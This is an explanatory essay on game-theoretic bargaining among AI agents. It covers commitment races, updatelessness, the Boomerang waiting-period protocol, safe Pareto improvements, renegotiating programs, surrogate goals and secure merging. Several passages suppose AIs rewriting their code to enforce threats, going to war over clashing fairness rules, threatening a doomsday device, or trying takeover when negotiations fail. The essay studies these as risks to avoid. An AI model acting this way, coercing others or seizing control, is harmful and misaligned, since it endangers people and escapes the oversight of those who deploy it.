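Rock-paper-scissors is the clearest case, since a player who can predict the opponent's move always wins. Dai pointed out that a player could avoid being predicted by basing its move on a calculation that the opponent lacks the computing power to repeat. When Yudkowsky asked about players with equal computing power, Dai proposed that each start from a random number and repeatedly apply a scrambling function to it until time runs out. Neither would then have time to complete both its own calculation and the other's.

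The predictor therefore wins in rock-paper-scissors, but the predicted driver wins in Chicken, provided the predictor then chooses by consequences. Dai's link between simulation and logical order can hold in both games, but being logically first is an advantage only in Chicken.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn their move in advance. They prove that this option never leaves the simulator worse off in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. They also give a game that is not zero-sum in which the option harms the simulator.

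| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. The simulator knows this, so it chooses Down and gets 2. But a column player who expects to be simulated has a reason to choose Right. The simulator's best reply is then Up, and it gets 1 instead of 2. This outcome becomes possible even if simulation is free and voluntary.

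In Chicken, the result depends on whether the simulator is certain to simulate the other driver. A simulator that is paid to do this always does, and the only equilibrium left has the other driver going Straight and getting 4. If simulating is free or costly, there is also an equilibrium in which the simulator goes Straight without simulating and the other driver Swerves. A driver who can predict the other therefore commits second only if it is expected to use that ability and give way.

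Kovařík and colleagues note that paid simulation can be good, bad or neutral for the simulator in games like Chicken, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Under the standard payoffs, it can't benefit the simulator, even ignoring the payment. The simulator gets 1, which is less than the 2 it would average if both drivers randomised and no more than it would get in either of the other two equilibria.

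Prediction can also help both players. In one example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything instead. If Alice can't test the AI's code, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can test it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Alice's problem is a lack of trust, whereas the drivers in Chicken disagree about who should give way.

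These results assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns, which is the third premise of Dai's argument. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely the results apply. The results also assume that simulation reveals the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players who can randomise in ways that simulation cannot predict. This protects a player in rock-paper-scissors, who can choose each move a third of the time, but not the simulator in Chicken, because a driver who wants the other to give way has no reason to hide its move.

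### Thinking less to decide earlier

If the predicted driver wins in Chicken, a driver with little computing power could have an advantage, as long as the other driver knows about this limitation. Dai saw this consequence of his proposal and asked why a good decision theory should produce "stupid winners".

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) explains how thinking affects an agent's position in logical time. A chess player considering a bishop move imagines the game that would follow, sees that it ends in defeat, and chooses another move. The actual move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time. Similarly, an agent that works out what another will do makes its own decision after the other's in logical time.

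In Chicken, a driver can do worse by thinking longer. Suppose a driver has thought for a minute and has only a vague idea of what the other will do. After another minute, the driver might conclude that the other will go Straight, and would then Swerve. If the other driver can foresee this, it has a reason to go Straight. The first driver might do better to commit to going Straight now, before it makes a prediction that would lead it to Swerve.

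Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), points out that a driver can lose its position in this way without running the other's program. Thinking about the other driver's incentives is already a rough simulation, and may reveal something the driver would rather not have learned. Schelling's parachutist could break the receiver on the radio, but a driver would find it harder to stop its own reasoning at the right point without first seeing where it leads.

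Deciding early also keeps more options open in one respect, because the agent can still choose to wait and think. Once it has thought for an hour, it cannot go back and decide as it would have after a minute.

A driver gains nothing by cutting its reasoning short unless the other driver can tell where it stopped. Dai saw two further obstacles for an agent that deliberately uses less computing power. Its opponent may reason the same way and also cut back, or may be too weak to simulate the agent and so have no reason to believe it has cut back. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for rational agents to compete at being stupid. An agent too weak to follow the thought "I simulate you simulating me" could not use Yudkowsky's theory.

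Computing power doesn't determine logical order either. Demski argues that a weak reasoner can often predict a much stronger one from how similar agents behave in similar situations, though such predictions are never certain. A weak driver may notice that capable drivers usually Swerve when they meet StraightBot, without having to simulate any of them in detail. The strong driver can predict the weak one too, so each decision can depend on the other. Demski describes logical time as an informal aid to intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. Nobody has a general way to calculate which of two agents comes first.

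### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a commitment race as a situation in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The agents would do better as a group if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each has a reason to commit sooner.

Kokotajlo attributes the problem to consequentialists, which he defines narrowly as agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. He calls them cowards because, when a threat leaves them with only bad options, they take the least bad one, even though this rewards the threat. He also calls them bullies because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.

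In this argument, an agent commits first if it commits before learning about the other agent, and the other learns of that commitment before making its own. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and, when it chooses, yields to any commitments it has learned about by then. An agent can therefore win the race even if it commits late by the clock.

A race can end badly even if neither agent means to bully the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for dividing a gain fairly, but they often produce different splits. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

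One objection is that agents capable of making such commitments would see the danger and choose better ones. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking needed to choose well. An agent may commit while it is still less wise than the people now worrying about the problem.

Another objection is that humans face similar incentives, yet threats and damaging fights are fairly rare. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have held it for long, but an AI might be able to alter its code so that it would carry out its threat. Reputation may also restrain AIs less than people if a single threat can be devastating or if the victim cannot retaliate.

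He presents this as a possibility and says he isn't certain it is a big problem. The payoffs in Chicken also limit the incentive to race, because committing to StraightBot without looking is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the other driver has done the same is below one half. The danger is greatest when each agent believes that few others are racing.

### Updatelessness

An updateless agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned anything, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. Soto illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent is asked for $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

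In Chicken, an updateless driver can make a credible threat. A driver that chooses by consequences Swerves once it learns that the other runs StraightBot. An updateless driver instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned this. If it thought the other driver would probably predict its policy and respond to it, that policy may have been FairBot's, in which case it goes Straight even though the threat has failed.

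Soto argues that updatelessness does not end the race, even though an updateless driver does not give way just because it has learned of a commitment. A driver's policy depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it learned anything. If the prior makes it likely that the other driver will give way, the best policy is to go Straight regardless. Two updateless drivers with such priors will crash, whatever they could learn about each other. Soto cites Demski's description of such a meeting as “a race to make the most uninformed decision”.

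Soto sees a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent that responds to what it learns can avoid a crash, but others can exploit its responses. Refusing to respond makes an agent harder to exploit, but means it keeps acting on beliefs that may be badly wrong. Others could still influence an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned.

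Yudkowsky rejected this picture in a reply to Soto, saying that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Only an agent that lets new information override its policy has to worry about what it learns. This fairly corrects the image of an agent that is afraid to think, but it doesn't help two drivers whose earlier selves both wanted to go Straight.

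Another reader suggested designing agents that try to coordinate first. If the other driver has committed to going Straight, these agents would go Straight often enough to make it regret the commitment. Soto replied that whether this works depends on what the agents believe about each other. The other driver might have decided in advance to punish any standard of fairness that differs from its own.

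Complete updatelessness and complete responsiveness are the two ends of a range, and an agent could respond to some kinds of information and not others. Soto thinks some kinds are probably safe to learn, and that superintelligent agents might discover this before they get caught in a race. He doesn't expect them all to settle on the same point in the range, and he sees a less than 50% chance that most of them would do so and coordinate easily. This estimate is a judgement about agents nobody has observed, and Soto offers no calculation for it.

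### Refusing to give way

Yudkowsky responds to commitment races mainly by rejecting the third premise of Dai's argument. He thinks races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. He would accept an unfair demand with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. An agent that foresees this has no reason to rush to make the demand.

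Kokotajlo largely agreed and said this was why he had defined consequentialists so narrowly. He still worried about AIs that people might build. Under textbook theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best reply to its opponent, and an AI could learn that rule from its designers or its surroundings. It might enter a race before learning a better rule.

Dai was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and said that he and everyone else who tried had gotten stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying difficulty either, and that he had meant to describe what a solution would have to look like.

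As with FairBot, refusal deters only an agent that predicts it. One participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo added that an exploiter can use the same reasoning as the refuser. The exploiter may adopt a firm rule against accepting fair terms because it expects to lose bargaining power if it compromises. The refuser then avoids being exploited but still crashes.

Kokotajlo accepted this but argued that if most agents refuse unfair demands, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights, so fewer agents have a reason to try it. He expects evolution, culture or training to have given most agents some defences of this kind before they think about game theory. He thinks these defences favour fairness overall, but not enough to solve the problem.

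In a 2025 online discussion, Vladimir Nesov argued that refusing the demands of an opponent that can no longer be deterred can still serve a purpose, because it punishes the opponent's earlier decision to become that way. Suppose an agent makes itself as unyielding as a rock and demands most of a pie. The rock cannot respond to a refusal, but if the agent could predict the refusal before becoming a rock, it had a reason not to become one.

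An agent might try to hide where the rock came from, so that others would treat it as a natural obstacle and give way. Nesov replied that this can't work for long as a general strategy. If most of the rocks that make demands used to be bullies, other agents will start to suspect all rocks and refuse to give way.

Applied to Chicken, Nesov's point is that a threat has to deter StraightBot's designer rather than StraightBot itself. This supports submitting FairBot when enough designers choose their programs by predicting the reply. But a driver who refuses to swerve against StraightBot still gets 0 in that game, and benefits from the policy only if it made StraightBot a less likely opponent.

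### Committing before looking

In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents need not rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent has to commit before it simulates the other, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other to simulate. Until then, it can think carefully about what to commit to. If both agents do this, neither gains by making a threat, because the other will have committed before seeing it.

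Chicken gives a driver only two moves, but the post considers agents who can choose how much to demand. Each commits to taking a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both commit to 49%, there is no conflict. If both demand 51%, their commitments tell each of them to punish the other in two ways:

- It destroys whatever the other takes above 49%.
- For every percentage point by which its own share falls short of 51%, it destroys another half a point of the other's.

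Each punishment leads to another, because every loss increases the shortfall that triggers the next one. The punishments level off when each side has 47% of the pie, so the clash leaves each side only two percentage points below a demand of 49%.

The second punishment is meant to discourage large gambles. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. If the gamble failed, the agent would still keep 49%, so it would lose nothing by trying.

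Committing before looking removes the need to hurry but leaves the agents with a simultaneous choice, which in Chicken is again between StraightBot and YieldBot. Dividing a pie is safer because a small disagreement does little harm and capable agents might guess each other's demands fairly well. The plan also requires the agents to think about what to demand without accidentally predicting each other's commitments. Because of this requirement, the post's author became less certain on 13 April that the solution works, but still put the chance at 75%.

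Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that has committed never to give way could make one exception, yielding to a rock that became a rock without realising that the agent would make this exception. Yielding to such a rock is better than fighting it. It also doesn't seem to encourage others to become rocks, since the exception excludes anyone who became a rock to exploit it.

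If many agents add this exception, an agent benefits from becoming a rock without knowing that it will benefit. An agent that commits early, before it has thought about how others will respond, may then do better than one that thinks first. This brings back the race to commit first, which the plan was supposed to remove.

The author thought Nesov's account might still provide an answer, but only if a refusal can influence agents that are too simple to simulate the one refusing. The author suggested this might be possible because a complex mind may make some decisions by simple rules that a simpler mind can imagine.

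The exception would also be hard to apply in a program game. StraightBot has the same source code whether its designer foresaw the exception or never thought about the other driver. To tell the two cases apart, a program would need evidence about how the designer made the choice, which the disclosed code doesn't contain.

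## Limiting the damage when commitments conflict

If agents cannot avoid racing to commit, some of their commitments will clash. In Chicken, a clash leaves both drivers with 0, so making crashes rarer or less harmful would help even if nobody has settled who ought to give way. A driver could refuse unfair demands only some of the time. The drivers could also allow a period for withdrawing commitments, or agree in advance on something to do instead of crashing.

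### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky illustrates his rule for unfair demands with a $10 split. Two players can divide the money if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. If the first demands $6 and the second considers $5 fair, then under his rule, the second accepts slightly less than five times in six. The first player then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done at least as well by asking for $5.

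The same rule covers larger demands. The chance of giving in has to stay just below the fair share divided by the demand.

| Demand | Chance of giving in (just below) | Demander's average | Refuser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Refusing every time would make the demand even less profitable, but if the other player sincerely believed that $6 was fair, both that player and Yudkowsky would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a small disagreement leads to only a few refusals.

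In Chicken, StraightBot's designer gets 4 if the other program Swerves, while a designer who cooperates gets 3. If the other program goes Straight with probability r, StraightBot's designer gets 4(1 − r) on average, which is below 3 when r is above one quarter. Suppose a designer changes YieldBot so that it goes Straight against StraightBot 26% of the time. StraightBot's designer then gets 2.96 on average, and YieldBot's designer gets 0.74 instead of the 1 from always Swerving. FairBot also deters designers from using StraightBot, but FairBot's designer gets 0 against it.

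This makes refusal worthwhile in more cases. If the other designer is 30% likely to have chosen StraightBot regardless, FairBot is better than YieldBot only when the chance of being predicted is above 15%. For the program that refuses 26% of the time, the threshold is 3.9%. That program still gains 2 when the other designer predicts it, but loses only 0.26 when it meets a fixed StraightBot.

A bully program might go Straight only part of the time. If it goes Straight with probability s, regardless of the source code it reads, the refuser must go Straight with a probability above s/(2 + 2s) to keep the expected payoff of the bully's designer below 3. This threshold is one quarter for s = 1 and one sixth for s = 1/2. The refuser's random draw must also be unpredictable. A program that could predict the draw would go Straight only when the refuser was about to Swerve, and would average 3.22.

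A margin this thin protects the refuser only if the other designer knows which program theirs will meet. Suppose the designer doesn't know, and a share y of the other drivers always give way to StraightBot while the rest refuse 26% of the time. StraightBot then averages 2.96 + 1.04y, which is more than 3 if one driver in 25 always gives way. If half always give way, the rest have to refuse at least half the time to make bullying unprofitable. If more than three quarters always give way, bullying is profitable even when the rest always refuse.

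The rule also doesn't help against a designer who committed before looking, because the refuser still crashes a quarter of the time without deterring anyone.

### When both sides punish

The rule assumes the refuser knows what is fair, but the other driver may disagree. Suppose the row player believes it deserves 3.5 and the column player deserves 2, and submits a program that Swerves half the time. The column player thinks both should get 3.

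If the column player goes Straight just over one sixth of the time, the row player averages less than 3. This doesn't lower the column player's own average, because Swerving and going Straight both average 2 against a driver who Swerves half the time. The row player would therefore want a program that goes Straight whenever the column player refuses to Swerve, which requires the two programs to share their random numbers. Every refusal then causes a crash, and a crash probability just over one seventh is enough to keep the row player below 3, since the row player averages 3.5 when the column player Swerves and 3.5 × 6/7 = 3. Refusing now lowers the column player's average from 2 to about 1.71.

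The outcome is worse if both drivers make such demands. Suppose each believes that it deserves 3.5 and the other deserves 2. A coin toss decides whose demand is considered, and the other driver accepts it with a probability just under 4/7, so that the demander averages no more than 2. The other driver then averages about 2 × 4/7, or 1.14. Before the toss, each driver can expect about 1.57, and they crash about 43% of the time. If they simply randomised as in ordinary Chicken, they would average 2 each and crash 25% of the time.

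Programs that read each other's source code could lose less when their commitments conflict. Each driver is willing to let the other have a payoff of 2, so the programs could use a shared random number to both Swerve two thirds of the time and crash otherwise. Each designer then gets 2, and neither has let the other gain from an excessive demand.

A reader of Soto's post on updatelessness described a version of this for Chicken with open source code. Alice's and Bob's programs first attempt a "logical handshake", in which they look for a joint plan that is best overall by both programs' standards. If those standards are incompatible, each program falls back on its own policy. Alice's program caps Bob's average payoff at what he would have received under her plan, minus a small penalty, and does as well as it can for Alice within that limit. Bob's program treats Alice the same way.

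Suppose Alice's plan gives both players 3, and Bob's gives him 3.5 and her 2. With a penalty of 0.1 on each side, Bob gets 0.1 less than Alice's plan offers him, or 2.9, and Alice gets 0.1 less than Bob's plan offers her, or 1.9. The penalty gives each designer a reason to move towards the other's standard. For example, if Alice's penalty shrinks in proportion to the disagreement, Bob gets 2.95 by lowering his claim to 3.25, and 3 by accepting her plan.

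The reader justified this by arguing that choosing how to make decisions is itself a move in the game, so Alice should choose the method that rewards Bob most for playing his part in her plan. The reader hoped this would let agents learn anything about each other without harm. Soto replied that only complete updatelessness fully achieves this, which again makes the problem depend on what the agents believed at the start.

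### A waiting period

Some crashes happen only because one driver learns of the other's commitment too late. Driver A throws out the steering wheel, and driver B, who hasn't seen this, does the same a moment later. B would have Swerved if B had known. The Boomerang protocol, which is meant for this case, makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, as if the wheel flew back to the driver, who could then catch it or let it go.

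The protocol needs a shared register, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. It has three basic rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after the waiting period, and nobody can end the period early.
- Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or revert it, and opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early gets the power to cancel the commitment.
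- The decision may depend on another agent's decision only if that agent's waiting period ends first.

Suppose the waiting period is one minute. At 0:01 Alice publishes a commitment to go Straight, and at 0:02 Bob, who has not seen it, does the same. At 0:53 Bob submits a sealed decision to revert if Alice keeps her commitment. At 0:55 Alice submits a decision to keep it. Her commitment becomes binding at 1:01. Bob's would have become binding at 1:02, but his decision to revert now takes effect and he Swerves. Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1. If both had gone Straight, each would have got 0.

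Several of the protocol's details are meant to prevent new races. If agents could end the waiting period early, each would hurry to be first. An agent that seals its decision at once also hints that it won't revert, so agents might race to seal. The protocol's designer suggested banning sealed decisions until part of the period has passed. A loophole remains because an agent could announce its decision publicly and give its key to a reliable third party, who seals and submits the decision on its behalf. Everyone else would then believe the announcement without having formally learned the sealed text.

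A fourth rule allows bargaining by letting Bob offer Alice the option to make her decision depend on a later commitment of his, which she may reject. If the drivers can pay each other, Bob could offer to Swerve and pay Alice 1.1 if she Swerves too. She would get 4.1 instead of 4, and he would get 1.9 instead of 1. Alice might keep rejecting offers in the hope of a better one until Bob ran out of time, so the protocol would also need a deadline for the last offer. Without payments, they would have nothing to bargain about, because any outcome that gives Bob more than 1 gives Alice less than 4.

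One reader objected that the first mover just keeps its commitment. Alice prefers a commitment that nobody can talk her out of, and Bob was always free to Swerve, so the reader didn't see what the delay changed. A defender replied that it helps Bob, who committed without knowing about Alice's commitment, and doesn't hurt Alice, whose commitment still binds first. This answers the objection for conflicts caused by slow news, but it also means that the protocol rewards whoever publishes first. If both drivers immediately commit to going Straight, and each has an even chance of being first, each averages 2.5. Without the protocol they would crash, so the protocol makes it safer to join the race.

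The protocol also relies on agents not making commitments outside the register. The reader noted that most real commitments use improvised methods specific to the agent, which no register controls. The protocol's designer considered adoption the hardest part and hoped that agents would use the register because everyone else did.

Even on the register, the order of publication may not determine who gives way. If Alice can read Bob's code and finds that his program never reverts, she does better to revert her own commitment, even though she published first. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, raises a related doubt about revocable commitments in general. In its example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could have agreed to back down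 if they found a conflict. But each may keep its commitment unconditional because it reasons that an opponent who expects it to back down will demand more.

### Replacing the crash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every player at least as well off as the original play would have, however that play would have gone, and sometimes better off. It doesn't determine who should win. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game for them and cannot assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

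In Chicken, two car owners could have their drivers race in a simulator first. The drivers value the simulated outcomes as in the standard table, so they face the same game as before and should play it the same way. If the simulation ends without a crash, the real cars make the same moves. If it ends in a crash, both real cars Swerve and each owner destroys 2 units of value, leaving each with 1. Neither owner can end up worse off, and each gains 1 whenever the drivers would have crashed. If the drivers randomise as in ordinary Chicken, the owners' average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

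The drivers have to treat the simulated crash as worth 0, although the owners get 1. If the drivers also counted it as 1, going Straight would never do worse than Swerving, and they would have little reason to Swerve. If the drivers' behaviour were already fixed, the owners could keep the 2 units instead of destroying them. But if the owners kept the units while they could still choose their drivers, each would pick one who always goes Straight, since the worst result would be 3.

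*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes this reasoning and applies it to commitments that others can verify afterward. It assumes that players will reach corresponding outcomes in two games with the same structure, provided neither game contains a move that is worse than some other move whatever the opponent does. The second game is a safe Pareto improvement on the first if each outcome that could occur in the first corresponds to one in the second that is at least as good for everyone, and at least one of these is strictly better for someone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison for a friend who has to choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The friend can sometimes tell which game is better without knowing which equilibrium Alice and Bob would reach in either.

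The simulated race is what Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, call a token game. Its moves matter only because the players have committed to act on the result. In earlier work, the players could respond to the result only with moves from the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let them destroy value, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outside party. They report that these methods substantially outperformed the earlier ones in their experiments.

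### Programs that renegotiate

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea leaves two gaps. First, many different improvements may be available, and players who insist on different ones may still fight. In the territory example, one country might accept only a lottery based on its chance of winning the war, while the other might accept only an even lottery. Second, it is unclear when players who act on beliefs about each other would each choose to take part.

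DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, address both gaps with programs that renegotiate. A designer starts with any program, called the default, and wraps it in a second one:

```
Renegotiator(other):
    if other is also a Renegotiator:
        planned = the moves our two defaults would make
        if we would both replace planned with the same outcome:
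            return my move in that outcome
        return my move in planned
    return the move my default makes against other
```

Each program may only propose replacing the planned outcome with one that leaves both players at least as well off. If the defaults are StraightBot and FairBot, the planned outcome is a crash, which gives each player 0. If both wrappers propose the same replacement worth 1 to each player, the players get that outcome instead. If the proposed replacements differ, the players still crash.

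The agenda gives a more dramatic case in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. After wrapping their programs, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, both try to take over without using the device. The outcome may still be terrible for the loser, but both prefer it to the device being triggered.

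If a designer wraps a default program so that it can renegotiate, and the other program doesn't renegotiate, the wrapper plays the default. If the other program renegotiates to a different outcome, both programs play the moves their defaults would have played. If the two agree on a replacement, the designer does at least as well as under the defaults. The wrapper therefore never lowers the designer's payoff, provided that other programs respond to it as they would have responded to the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues have to assume this condition, which a program that went Straight against every Renegotiator would violate, but they think it implausible that designers would expect such punishment.

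This argument requires only that each designer choose what looks best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, so the designers need not be in equilibrium. If each expects the other to give way, both may submit StraightBot, and the wrapper protects them from the resulting crash. The argument does assume that designers choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, since the proof shows only that wrapping does no harm.

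### Agreeing on a replacement

Even with the wrapper, the players still disagree about which outcome should replace a crash. The row player wants 4,1 and the column player wants 1,4. If each proposes only its favourite, they crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm therefore has each program announce a set of replacements that it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

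Each player's set has to depend on the other player's program. Suppose the row player wants to add the outcome 1,1 to its set as a fallback. Against some opponents this is harmless, because the sets would not have overlapped otherwise. But another opponent might have accepted a replacement worth 2 to the row player and 0.5 to itself. With 1,1 also in the overlap, the rule might pick 1,1, and the row player would get 1 instead of 2. Making the set conditional on the opponent's program lets the row player include the fallback only where it helps.

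What each player can safely offer depends on its opponent's worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In Chicken, a player's worst efficient outcome is the one where it Swerves and the other goes Straight, which gives it 1 under the standard payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs, here (1, 1), the Pareto meet minimum.

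When the defaults would crash, each player adds every replacement that gives the other exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Both players' sets contain 1,1, so the programs always have an outcome they can agree on. They could reach it without destroying any value by Swerving together one time in three and crashing otherwise, so the guarantee is modest.

Each player is willing to make this offer because it doesn't reward the opponent for being stubborn. The column player could have got 1 by giving way completely, so it has no reason to hold out for a fallback worth 1. If the row player offered 3,3 instead, the column player might stop accepting 4,1 in order to get 3, and the row player would then regret the offer.

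The theorem makes this an assumption about beliefs, namely that each designer is certain that adding these particular replacements won't make the other program withdraw any replacement it would have accepted. Under this assumption and the earlier one about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every designer expects to do at least as well by adding them as by leaving them out. If all designers add them, each gets at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum. Macé and colleagues apply the result to mutually assured destruction, where programs of this kind avoid annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

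They relate the bound to a 2013 proposal by Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong for players with different ideas of fairness. That procedure gives the same guarantee if everybody uses it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each player would prefer to use it. The two approaches coincide in the extreme case where each driver thinks that only the 4,1 outcome in its own favour is fair, and so lets the other have at most 1.

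In Chicken, 1 is also the security value, so a designer could guarantee it by submitting SwerveBot. The advantage of renegotiating is that the designer can still get 3 or 4 against other programs. But the guarantee cannot exceed 1 without stronger assumptions, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and each round must improve the outcome for both players. If each designer expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each offers as little as the rules allow, and both may finish barely above 1 when they could have gotten 3 each.

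The players also need the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of rule is a matter of convention, like choosing a programming language. A designer who dislikes the rule can change the set their program offers and get the same result as under another rule, so no designer gains by insisting on a particular one. The programs must still recognise each other as renegotiators, which is harder if their designers have never met.

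### A cheaper crash and bolder programs

If crashes do less damage, designers may take more risks. The table extends the earlier example of three programs: it wraps every program and replaces the payoffs from every crash with 1 each.

| | YieldBot | StraightBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YieldBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **StraightBot** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

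If StraightBot also renegotiates, YieldBot loses its one advantage over FairBot, which was getting 1 instead of 0 against StraightBot. FairBot then does no worse by refusing to give way. A designer who thinks the other designer might predict their choice now has a reason to submit FairBot and none to submit YieldBot.

Renegotiation also makes StraightBot more attractive. A designer who submits it instead of FairBot gets 1 more against YieldBot and 2 less against FairBot, where the loss used to be 3. StraightBot is now the better choice if YieldBots are more than twice as common as FairBots, whereas before they had to be more than three times as common. If there are no FairBots, StraightBot never does worse than YieldBot. Two designers who reason this way both submit StraightBot and get 1 each. Without renegotiation, the fear of a crash might have led them both to Swerve.

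DiGiovanni calls this kind of problem moral hazard, the term insurers use for people who take more risks once they are covered. An opponent may therefore agree to renegotiate only with agents whose demands don't rise as a result. The agenda offers two ways to define this:

- **Participation independence** means that the agent makes the same demands as it would have if its opponent had not taken part.
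- **Foreknowledge independence** means that it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that its opponent would not take part.

Suppose a designer would submit FairBot if it knew the other side would not renegotiate, but submits a wrapped StraightBot because it expects a crash to do little damage. The designer satisfies participation independence, because StraightBot makes the same demand whether or not the other program renegotiates, but violates foreknowledge independence, because its expectations changed the demand. Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for DiGiovanni and colleagues' results. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence also matters, though according to the agenda, the argument for it is less clear.

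### Open problems

The results assume that designers choose their programs independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption, but DiGiovanni says this needs more careful checking, because an agent that moves first can try to influence the other's choice. More speculatively, an advanced AI might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

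The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also fail. It is most plausible if agents respond to the exact terms of each other's programs. But an agent that fears exploitation may avoid learning those terms and check only whether its opponent renegotiates. It might then demand more from any opponent that does.

The second algorithm needs repair because it offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same type of program, even one that has become more demanding. In Chicken, such an opponent could hold out for 4 and still fall back on 1. Offering the fallback only to opponents that haven't become more demanding seems like a simple fix, though DiGiovanni says the formal details still need confirming.

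An agent also has to verify what its opponent *would* have demanded in other circumstances. Readable code makes this possible in principle, but it may be much harder if the opponent is a large AI system whose behaviour nobody can prove. One alternative is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor and makes the successor care about slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the new goal, and if they carry out the threat, the original goal is unharmed. The opponent would only have to verify the new goal, though the agenda lists whether this is enough as an open question.

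Oesterheld has pointed out that showing an improvement beats the default doesn't show that players should choose it, because some third strategy might be better for one of them than both. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from any program the designer might consider, but only under their assumptions about beliefs. A later post, from 2026, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, discusses why an agent might still opt out. The agent might be tempted to demand more, worry about signalling aggressiveness, or find it difficult to choose among improvements. The post also explains when each obstacle can be overcome.

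Before agents understand these methods, they may also lose the option of using them. The agenda gives the example of a developer who sets a seemingly prudent rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed the humans, no one could approve a change, so the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage.

DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it decides what to demand has something to lose if that goal is threatened. If it sets its demands first, it does so knowing that threats won't affect anything it cares about, and its opponent has less reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

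## Secure merging and other ways to enforce agreements

Programs that renegotiate still leave each agent in control of its own car. In 2009 Dai proposed that two agents could build one machine, hand it everything they own and let it make all later decisions. This is secure merging, and it has four steps:

1. The agents bargain over the joint machine's program. One makes a proposal, the other makes a counterproposal, and they continue until they agree.
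2. They build the machine together, and each checks during construction that it will run the agreed program. This is Freeman's procedure with two owners instead of one.
3. Each agent transfers its resources to the machine.
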